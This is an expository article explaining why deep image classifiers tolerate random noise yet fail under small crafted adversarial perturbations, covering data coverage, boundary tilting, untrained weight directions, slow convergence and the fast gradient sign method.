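# Why deep networks withstand natural noise but fail on crafted perturbations

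## The puzzle and the proposed explanation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 7. Many of the most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, to reduce its errors. A well-trained network makes few mistakes on new pictures of the same kind, and it can still label them correctly under random speckle heavy enough to trouble a human reader.

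The same network can correctly label a picture of a cat, then label it a truck after a change too faint for a person to notice. Someone with access to the network's weights can work out such a change. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, a term Ian Goodfellow coined while helping to write the paper that made the effect famous. Goodfellow (2018) notes that the term has no standard definition. He prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not the change is small, but the puzzle here concerns small changes.

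It remains a puzzle why deep networks withstand natural noise but fail on crafted perturbations. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard network labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 0% under an attack that changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range.

### A classifier as a division of space

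A network receives an image as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a long-standing test collection, are grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 brightness values. Colour images take three values per pixel, so a 32 by 32 image from the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 image, a common size for photographs, has 150,528. One second of speech at 16,000 samples per second is likewise a list of 16,000 numbers.

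Each picture is a point in a space with one axis per pixel value, so brightening one pixel moves the point along one axis. A classifier is a function that gives every point a label, which divides the space into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes from one class to another. The network computes a probability for each class and returns the class with the highest one. It does this even for the vast majority of points, which look like television static, because an ordinary classifier has no "none of these" output.

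A careful person would also divide the same space, though nobody can write that division down. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) locates adversarial examples where the person's division and the network's differ. This is nearly a definition, so it still leaves unexplained why such places lie so close to pictures that the network classifies correctly.

In older recognition systems, the learned part had no access to most of this space. It worked only on a small set of measurements chosen by engineers, such as edge directions in an image or the energy in a few bands of sound. An end-to-end network learns the whole mapping from raw pixels or raw waveform to label, so it can use all 3,072 or 150,528 input numbers, and an attacker can change any of them.

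Changes to an input come in two sorts. Natural variation is whatever happens without an attacker: sensor noise, weather, a new pose, an unfamiliar accent. A crafted perturbation is a small change that somebody has found by search or optimisation because it makes the network err. Write $x$ for the original input and $\delta$ for the change, so that the network receives $x+\delta$. Two measures of the size of $\delta$ recur throughout the literature:

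$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 size of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. Two changes with nearly the same L2 size can have very different L-infinity sizes. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity limit is 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by that amount gives an L2 size of about 1.74. Switching three of the numbers from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone gives nearly the same L2 size but an L-infinity size of 1. Neither measure tracks what people see. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a change in one corner pixel has the same L-infinity size as an equal change across the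 entire image.

Salvatore and colleagues count an attack as successful if the perturbation is within the size limit, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, and the most probable class at $x+\delta$ is no longer the correct one. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no such $\delta$ exists. Researchers cannot check every point within the limit, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that figure.

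### How an attacker finds the change

Training a network starts from a measure of error, $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct label. The error is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the weights is a list of how fast the error would rise as each weight increased. Over many examples, training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the opposite direction to the gradient, to reduce the error. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing the gradient, works from the output back through the layers.

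An attacker extends the same computation to the input, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels. The gradient with respect to $x$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the error would rise if that pixel grew brighter. The attacker moves the picture a short way in the direction of the gradient, pulls it back if the total change exceeds the limit, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the label changes. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker measures the error against that label and moves the picture in the direction that reduces it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes doing this to a picture of an aeroplane by testing which direction in picture space raises the probability of "cat" and pushing the picture slightly that way.

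The procedure is simple enough that people found it by accident. Raj (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on machine learning systems*, recalls a doctoral student whose digit recogniser, in the summer of 2013, labelled a doodle of a monkey as a 2. Erasing the monkey's smile changed the label to 8. The student then sent the error back to the input, kept the corrections small, and found that they could make the recogniser label the monkey as any digit he chose.

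One step is often enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which sets

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Every pixel moves by the full allowance $\epsilon$, brighter or darker according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. With $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the range from no ink to full ink, one of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can read such digits easily. On photographs the change can be far smaller. In the example Raj reproduces from the same work, a shift of 0.007 per pixel changed a network's answer from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

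### The experiments of 2013

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to slip past learned filters in the early 2000s, and Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls it a misconception that the study of attacks on learned classifiers began in 2014. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) first appeared in 2013 and used gradients to evade neural networks and support vector machines (an older family of classifiers), first on handwritten digits and then on malicious PDF files. The later attacks on deep networks were surprising because the attacker had to change so little of the input, whereas nobody was surprised that a determined spammer could beat a filter.

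Christian Szegedy and colleagues measured this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also from 2013. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. To find it, they minimised the size of the change, multiplied by a constant, plus the network's error with respect to the wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows the gradient while building up an estimate of how the function being minimised curves.

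One experiment on handwritten digits compared crafted changes with random Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so it changed a typical pixel by as much as the full difference between white paper and black ink. The digits were barely legible, but accuracy was still 51%, compared with 10% for guessing. The crafted changes had a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel and reduced accuracy to 0%.

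The accuracy is zero by design, since the search continued until the network misclassified each digit. The finding is that a distortion of only 0.06 was enough. Over 784 pixels, that gives an L2 size of about 1.7, against about 28 for the noise, so a change about seventeen times smaller did more harm. Other networks, trained separately, also misclassified many of the altered digits.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that trained networks have "intrinsic blind spots", regions of input space where the network is wrong although it handles nearby inputs correctly. They pictured these regions as low-probability "pockets" that exist near almost every image but are so rare that a randomly chosen point around a test image would hardly ever land in one. Tanay and Griffin call the result the adversarial examples paradox, since the classes are well separated judging by test accuracy, yet the attacks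 make them seem to touch everywhere.

To show that both could be true at once, the 2013 paper used an analogy with the rational numbers, which are those that can be written as fractions. Tanay and Griffin turn this analogy into an explicit classifier. It is meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones, but it gives the correct sign to every irrational number and the wrong sign to every rational one. A real number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational, so the classifier scores 100% on any random test. But there are rationals arbitrarily close to every number. For example, the classifier is right about the square root of 2 but wrong about 1.4142, which differs from it by less than 0.00002.

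The comparison is loose, if only because digital images are finite in number and so cannot be dense in the mathematical sense. It does show that points can be rare under random sampling and still lie close to every test case. But it lacks a mechanism, as Tanay and Griffin observe, and nobody would expect training to produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks might be the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues soon argued nearly the reverse, that the networks are too linear.

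### The coverage explanation in four claims

Another answer, the coverage explanation, starts from the data. A network's training examples occupy a tiny part of a huge input space, and training does not determine what the network does in the rest. No single paper is the source of this explanation. Its parts appear in work with quite different aims, and together they make an argument with four claims.

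1. Training data cover almost none of the input space. With 256 brightness levels per number, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes obtainable datasets as "inherently sparse in high-dimensions" and adds that the empty areas will never be explored. Nor do the examples spread out evenly. Natural inputs seem to keep to a thin set, the data manifold, that varies in far fewer ways than there are pixels. The number of independent ways is its intrinsic dimension, which Salvatore and colleagues put at around 20 for the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class, using an estimator that tends to run low.

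2. Outside the covered parts, the network's behaviour is unconstrained. Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, give the fullest version. They combine the emptiness of the space with a second factor, the large number of redundant parameters in a deep network. Together these let training arrive at many different decision boundaries that fit the data about equally well. Where a boundary runs through empty space makes no difference to test accuracy, because no test example lies there, but it can make a large difference to robustness if the boundary passes close to the data. Biggio and colleagues had made a related point in 2013: training minimises average error over the inputs that occur, so a classifier's values are "relatively unconstrained" where none do.

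3. Natural variation stays in the covered parts. A new photograph of a cat differs from every cat in the training set, but on this view it differs in ways that the training set already illustrates, so the network is on familiar ground. Goodfellow and colleagues compare what a network learns to a "Potemkin village", a painted front that holds up for naturally occurring data and gives way at points that are improbable under the data distribution. Heavy random noise does not fit so neatly. A digit buried in static resembles nothing in the training set, so noise does leave the covered parts. To account for the 51%, the explanation needs an addition: the wrong answers out there must be placed so that a blind step seldom reaches one.

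4. An attacker can find the uncovered parts. The gradient with respect to the input makes this a matter of calculation, where noise has to rely on luck. OpenAI describes the resulting imbalance: a defended model would have to give good outputs for every possible input, and models work well on only a very small share of them. But reaching empty space is not enough for the attacker. Biggio and colleagues found it a nuisance, because a search that wandered into a region without data could stall there, at a point the classifier still labelled correctly. They added a term to the search that drew it back towards dense clusters of legitimate examples. For the coverage explanation to work, the uncovered parts must contain wrong answers within a short distance of ordinary inputs, and the gradient must lead to them.

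## What training data leave undetermined

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{7398}$ possible images of that size. Suppose, generously, that each training image determined the label of every image within the usual attack limit of 8/255 per colour value. Within that limit, each colour value has at most 17 options (the original, eight steps up and eight steps down), so the neighbourhood of each training image holds at most about $10^{3780}$ images. All 50,000 neighbourhoods together cover less than one part in $10^{3613}$ of the possible images. A training set a billion times larger would still cover less than one part in $10^{3604}$.

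The arithmetic is right, but the same count would imply that no network could label a new photograph, since new photographs seldom fall inside those neighbourhoods either. In fact, networks label about 95% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The count treats each image as a separate fact, whereas training picks one rule that applies to all images. A linear rule, for example, multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone who knew its exact output on 3,072 suitably varied images could work out its output on all the rest. The number of images missing from the training set therefore matters less than whether rules that agree on the training images can still disagree on others.

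The count also leaves out the low intrinsic dimension of natural images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, although each image is represented by 150,528 input numbers. In its experiments, the number of examples a classifier needed depended closely on the intrinsic dimension and very little on the input dimension. The large regions of input space that contain no natural images therefore have little effect on accuracy on ordinary pictures.

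The training data are compatible with both robust and fragile rules. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away, in L-infinity distance, from every training image of a different class. That is about seven times the usual perturbation of 0.031, so a boundary can separate the classes while staying more than 0.031 from these images. A robust rule that fits the data therefore exists, but training normally finds a fragile rule that also fits. Something other than fit to the data must determine which rule training finds.

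### Nearly every new image is an extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They count a new point as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. On this account, ordinary new photographs would almost always fall outside the hull, not just an attacker's pictures.

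Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that, for points drawn uniformly at random from a $d$-dimensional ball, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 as $d$ grows if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is below it. As a rough guide, that threshold is about $10^{13}$ points for 100 dimensions and about $10^{459}$ for 3,072. The geometric reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes, is that the volume of a high-dimensional body is concentrated near its surface. In a ball of 3,072 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius holds practically all of the volume.

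Low intrinsic dimension does not help here. Balestriero and colleagues built artificial data on a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and let the curve wind through more and more dimensions. The number of samples needed to surround a new point still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. This number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, which can be high even for a curve.

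Real images behave the same way. When Balestriero and colleagues cropped or shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially with the number of pixel values they kept. The share also fell quickly when they replaced the pixels with a network's internal description of each image. They took a standard network trained on ImageNet, which describes each image with 512 numbers, and picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 92% of CIFAR test images lay inside the training hull. With 20 the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero.

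If a network's behaviour were unconstrained everywhere outside the convex hull of its training data, as the simplest coverage explanation implies, it would fail on nearly every test image, because nearly all of them lie outside the hull. Test images are also more than slightly outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) computed the smallest change that would bring a test image into the hull, and found that such changes visibly affect the object in the picture. The nearest single training image was considerably further away than the hull. A follow-up, *Over-parameterization* (2022), calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited".

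*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that a fitted function can stay accurate outside the region its data came from, even with infinitely many input coordinates, and that its error still shrinks at a power-law rate. But whoever fits the function must build in how unequally it depends on its coordinates, so the method does not suit cases where this is unknown. Extrapolation succeeds where an assumption about the function makes up for missing data. For a network, the direction in which an input changes therefore matters more than whether the input lies outside the region of the training data. Natural variation mostly follows directions in which the training images already differ. Along directions in which they hardly differ, the outcome depends on the training method's implicit assumptions.

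### A linear classifier with 3,052 spare directions

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how this produces fragility. Let it compute $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and answer "cat" if the result is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Suppose that every natural image, in training or in testing, lies in a flat 20-dimensional subspace $P$ of the 3,072-dimensional input space. With labels $y = +1$ or $-1$ and the usual logistic error, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, the gradient for one training image is

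$$\nabla_w J = -\frac{y}{1 + e^{\,y\, w\cdot x}}\; x.$$

This is a multiple of the image $x$. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of a training image to $w$, and since all the images lie in $P$, all the steps do too. We can split the weights into a part within the subspace and a part at right angles to it, $w = w_P + w_\perp$. Training changes only $w_P$, so $w_\perp$ keeps its random starting values however long training lasts and however many images from $P$ it uses.

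No test on natural images can reveal this, because $w_\perp \cdot x = 0$ for every $x$ in $P$. The leftover weights do affect the distance from an image to the decision boundary, which is

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\sqrt{\|w_P\|_2^2 + \|w_\perp\|_2^2}}.$$

If an image has output 5 and the learned part of the weights has length 1, the boundary is at distance 5 when there are no leftover weights. If the initial weights are instead random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the leftover part covers 3,052 spare directions and has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{3052} \approx 5.52$, so the distance falls to $5/\sqrt{1 + 30.5} \approx 0.89$. The classifier gives the same answer as before on every natural image, but an attacker needs less than a fifth of the change. The shortest path to the boundary is made up of a change of 0.88 along directions in which natural images never differ and 0.16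 along directions in which they do. If the subspace has no special alignment with the pixels, an attacker can also reach the boundary by changing every pixel value by about 0.02, which is within the usual limit of 8/255.

Weight decay alters this picture. It is a common addition to training that shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step, so that $w$ becomes $(1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta \nabla_w J$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Within the subspace, the gradient makes up for the shrinkage. Outside it there is no gradient, so after $t$ steps

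$$w_\perp^{(t)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\, w_\perp^{(0)}.$$

The table below uses ordinary values of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$. For simplicity, it fixes the output at 5 and the length of the learned part at 1.

| Starting weights and training | Length of leftover part | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| All start at zero | 0 | 5.00 |
| Standard deviation 0.018, no decay | 1.00 | 3.54 |
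| Standard deviation 0.1, no decay | 5.52 | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation 0.1, decay for 10,000 steps | 3.35 | 1.43 |
| Standard deviation 0.1, decay for 50,000 steps | 0.45 | 4.55 |

The second row uses $1/\sqrt{3072}$, a common choice for an input this size, and the harm is modest. So the empty directions alone do not make the classifier fragile. Its fragility also depends on the starting point and the training method, and some choices are much worse than others. Frozen starting weights also cannot fully explain why deep networks fail on crafted perturbations, since weight decay is routine in training image classifiers and networks trained with it still fail.

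### Tilting the boundary

The leftover weights tilt the boundary, which would otherwise be perpendicular to the data subspace, by about 80 degrees in the worked example. The boundary still crosses the subspace in the same place, but it now passes close above and below the data. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and their version does not require the data to be perfectly flat.

Suppose that the two classes together form a cloud with variance 1 along one direction and a tiny variance $v$ along another. Tilting the boundary towards the thin direction, from angle $\theta_1$ to angle $\theta_2$, changes the label of a fraction

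$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

of the data, if the cloud is Gaussian. Tanay and Griffin work this out for $v = 10^{-6}$ and a tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle. Only 0.2% of the data change label. Yet for a typical point the distance to the boundary shrinks by the ratio of the cosines of the two angles, a factor of about six. A test set would have to be large to register the difference in accuracy at all.

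Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, not to leftover starting weights. A classifier can often get a few more training examples right by using directions in which the data barely vary, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. They tested this with support vector machines, whose training includes a penalty on large weights. Under a very strong penalty, the boundary approached the one halfway between the average images of the two classes, which minimises the effect. Under a weak penalty, it tilted and strong adversarial examples appeared.

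One of their artificial problems shows that directions in which the training data never vary need not make a classifier vulnerable. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The 5,000 pixels on the right therefore always change together, which leaves 4,999 directions in which the data never vary. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class nevertheless had no adversarial examples. The data did not determine how to divide the weight among the right-hand pixels, but the penalty on large weights led to a nearly equal division. The left-hand pixels received almost no weight, so pushing an image across the boundary meant turning its right half visibly grey.

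### Two-layer networks

A network with a hidden layer can have frozen weights too. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a network of the form

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (the "ReLU" of the title). Training adjusts the first-layer weights $w_i$ and leaves the output weights $u_i$ at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. The data lie in a subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions unused. As in the linear case, the gradient for each $w_i$ is a sum of multiples of training images, so the part of $w_i$ outside the subspace keeps its initial value.

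With the common starting variance of $1/d$, they prove that the gradient of the output with respect to the input, counting only off-subspace directions, has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden units active on that input. With half the units active and the dimensions of the worked example, this comes to about 0.5, so the output initially changes by 0.5 for each unit of distance along the steepest off-subspace direction. A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that a nearby input crosses the boundary, so they prove that separately. Their perturbation flips the label, lies entirely off the subspace, and points along the same line for every image, with only its sign and length depending on the image.

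This second theorem is weak at realistic sizes. It requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units for CIFAR-10 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the perturbation also has a large constant. For an output of 5 with a quarter of the units active and opposed to the current label, it permits a length of over 200, while two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart. The theorem matters because it shows how the perturbation scales with input size. In their setting, outputs stay small for the images nearest to being misclassified, while the length of an image grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so for large enough inputs the perturbation that flips the label is tiny relative to the image.

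Their experiments measure the actual magnitudes. They reduced MNIST digits to a 32-dimensional subspace, trained three-layer networks with the first layer initialized at various scales, and attacked 200 randomly chosen points. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for off-subspace and unrestricted attacks, as the theory predicts, but attacks confined to the subspace worked about as well as before. Shrinking the leftover weights therefore removes one source of fragility but not the fragility within the subspace. This fits wider doubts about off-manifold explanations. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) noted that only one earlier work had offered experimental evidence that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) builds on later findings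 of adversarial examples on the manifold.

Real photographs also break the assumption of a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to CIFAR-10. The top 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and the top 216 for 95%. The remaining directions still contain some variance, so training does adjust the weights along them. The set of natural images is also curved. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) distinguishes the intrinsic dimension of data from the number of flat dimensions needed to contain it. A curved surface, for example, has two dimensions but needs three to contain it. On a curved set, a direction that leaves the manifold at one image can run along it at another, so training on the second image changes weights that matter for the first. Melamed and colleagues leave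 curved manifolds as an open problem. Haldar et al. (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that in two-layer networks a larger gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension does not affect accuracy on natural data but makes the network more vulnerable to off-manifold attacks.

### Directions that training reaches late

If the remaining directions have some variance, the weights along them train slowly instead of staying frozen. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) base their explanation on this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*. They call high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance ones off-manifold, so an off-manifold direction in their sense can carry useful information. Their earlier preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024),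 uses the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little, but it separates the remaining cases.

Gradient descent learns the beak slowly because it uses one step size for every direction. The error changes sharply along high-variance directions, so the steps must be short to avoid overshooting. Along low-variance directions the error surface is nearly flat, and the same short steps make little progress. For a linear classifier and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues derive the number of steps needed to bring the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of their best values $w^*$. Along off-manifold directions it grows as

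$$T \sim \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{on}}}{\sigma_{\text{off}}}\right)^2 \log\frac{\|w^{(0)} - w^*\|}{\epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{on}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{off}}$ are the standard deviations of the data in the two kinds of direction. The on-manifold count lacks the squared factor. For a sense of scale, the 2,856 weakest directions of CIFAR-10 share 5% of its variance, which makes their average variance about 250 times smaller than that of the top 216. As $\sigma_{\text{off}}$ goes to zero the number of steps goes to infinity, which recovers the frozen weights of the earlier examples.

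Their second result explains why the problem can go unnoticed. If the classes overlap slightly along the on-manifold directions, the training error quickly drops to a low value roughly proportional to the overlap. Reducing it further depends on the slow directions. Training therefore looks finished when the classifier is accurate but its boundary is still badly placed. If the classes do not overlap on the manifold, the problem disappears because the fast directions are enough to separate them.

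This account and the frozen-weight account call for different remedies. In the worked example, the off-subspace weights were useless, so shrinking them only helped. Here the weights are useful but undertrained, so the remedy is to train longer or to use a second-order method, which estimates how sharply the error curves in each direction and takes longer steps where it curves less. Weight decay could do harm if it shrinks the weight on the beak faster than training increases it.

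Haldar and colleagues tested both remedies on small convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the training error was close to zero after about 10 epochs, or passes through the training set, but they continued for 1,000 epochs. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed flat, while robust accuracy kept rising, and rose faster with a second-order method. On MNIST, robust accuracy reached about 80% against changes of 0.3 per pixel, where earlier work had reported 3.5% for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, where the second-order method took too much computation, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit. They compare this with earlier reports of 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training, which trains on crafted perturbations.

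A network that has never seen a crafted perturbation should not easily beat one trained on them, and the attack in these tests was weak. With a limit of 8/255, it took four steps of 2/255 from a single starting point, so it could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. The long training also makes the measurement less reliable, because a network's outputs tend to grow as training continues, until it gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient is practically zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, although adversarial examples may be close by. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates this on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient vanished for almost every pixel. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its predicted labels, made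 the same attack far more effective.

It is uncertain how much of the reported gain this explains. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found the same masking in many conventionally trained networks. For a simple CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, correcting for it lowered measured accuracy by 8.71% under a one-step attack, but by only 0.87% under a multi-step one. These results may not apply to a network trained for 4,000 epochs. Until someone tests such networks with stronger attacks, the theorems on slow convergence are better supported than the 60% figure.

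The same doubt applies to Haldar and colleagues' finding that longer training did not make networks with batch normalisation more robust. Batch normalisation is a common technique that rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples. They attribute the result to the kind of boundary it favours, which keeps all training examples at a similar margin instead of making the smallest margin as large as possible. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) had already attributed vulnerability to the technique. But if batch normalisation also changes how large the outputs grow, it would change how well a weak attack works, and this would look the same as an effect of the boundary.

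### What end-to-end input changes

A hand-designed front end removes many of these directions before learning begins. In the simplest case, an engineer chooses 20 measurements, each a weighted sum of the pixels, and the classifier sees only $z = Ax$, where $A$ has 20 rows and 3,072 columns. Any change $\delta$ with $A\delta = 0$ leaves the measurements unchanged, so an attacker gains nothing from these 3,052 independent directions. The training data can determine all 20 of the classifier's weights. If the measurements match the 20 directions in which natural images vary, with no amplification, the boundary in the worked example is back at distance 5. Older speech recognisers got a similar benefit from their few frequency bands. An end-to-end network has to learn to ignore the 3,052 directions, but it can't learn this from the training images because they don't vary in those directions.

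This protection depends on the measurements. If one row of $A$ multiplies some pattern of pixels by 10, a change of 0.5 in the picture becomes a change of 5 in the measurement, and the classifier is fragile even though it never receives the raw pixels. A larger number of raw inputs does not always make a classifier more fragile. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the input dimension rose more than fiftyfold, but a linear support vector machine had the same 2.7% error rate, and the changes needed to fool it were just as visible.

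Convolutional networks complicate the contrast because their design restricts the first layer. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and the network reuses them at every position in the image. Small patches of real photographs vary at least a little in all 27 directions, so hardly any first-layer weight is frozen as the subspace examples require. Many patterns of fine detail still have very low variance, so tilting and slow convergence can still occur.

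Haldar and colleagues report that removing spare directions from images does not make networks robust in practice, which suggests that these directions are not the whole problem. They cite attempts using principal component analysis, which keeps the high-variance directions and drops the rest. By their account, this fails because low-variance directions can still be useful for classification. For example, an engineer who kept only the high-variance measurements would keep wing length and discard the beak, and the classifier would go on confusing hummingbirds with large insects.

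## Why random noise misses and a chosen direction hits

Suppose an image $x$ lies at distance $r$ from a flat decision boundary, and $u$ is the unit vector pointing from $x$ along the shortest path to the boundary. A change $\delta$ alters the label only if its component along $u$, $u \cdot \delta$, is greater than $r$. Its components in the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $u$ have no effect on the label. An attacker who knows $u$ therefore needs a step only slightly longer than $r$.

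Isotropic noise adds an independent random number to every coordinate, here a Gaussian one with standard deviation $s$. The component along $u$ is the sum of the terms $u_i\delta_i$, and its variance is $s^2(u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2) = s^2$, because $u$ has length 1. The noise therefore moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a typical distance of only $s$, and it crosses with probability

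$$P(u\cdot\delta > r) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $z$. The input dimension $d$ does not appear in this formula. It does affect the total length of the noise, which is close to $s\sqrt{d}$, since $d$ squares with an average of $s^2$ add up to about $s^2 d$.

For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072. Suppose the boundary is at distance 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The noise then has a length of about 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary. Yet it crosses the boundary only if its component along $u$ is more than five standard deviations above zero, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. To cross in one draw out of six, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.5 and a length of almost 28, which is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the length of the crafted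 perturbation.

The same formula gives a rough check on the 2013 experiment with handwritten digits, where crafted changes had an L2 size of about 1.7 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 produced a 49% error rate. Such noise would push an image across a flat boundary at distance 1.7 about 4.5% of the time. Each digit has nine wrong labels, so nine boundaries at that distance would produce an error rate of at most 40%, below the actual 49%. The network therefore tolerated this noise no better than one would expect with boundaries that close.

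### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues found the same asymmetry by analyzing individual pixels. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by $w\cdot\delta$. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\epsilon$, choosing the signs so that every pixel shifts the output in the same direction. For $d$ pixels and an average weight magnitude of $a$, the total change is $\epsilon a d$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of similar size the typical total is $\epsilon a\sqrt{d}$.

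With the usual limit of 8/255, an average weight of 0.01 and 3,072 inputs, the aligned change moves the output by 0.96 and the random one by about 0.017. No single input contributes more than about 0.0003 in either case. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside pictures. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even though the rest of the picture is far stronger.

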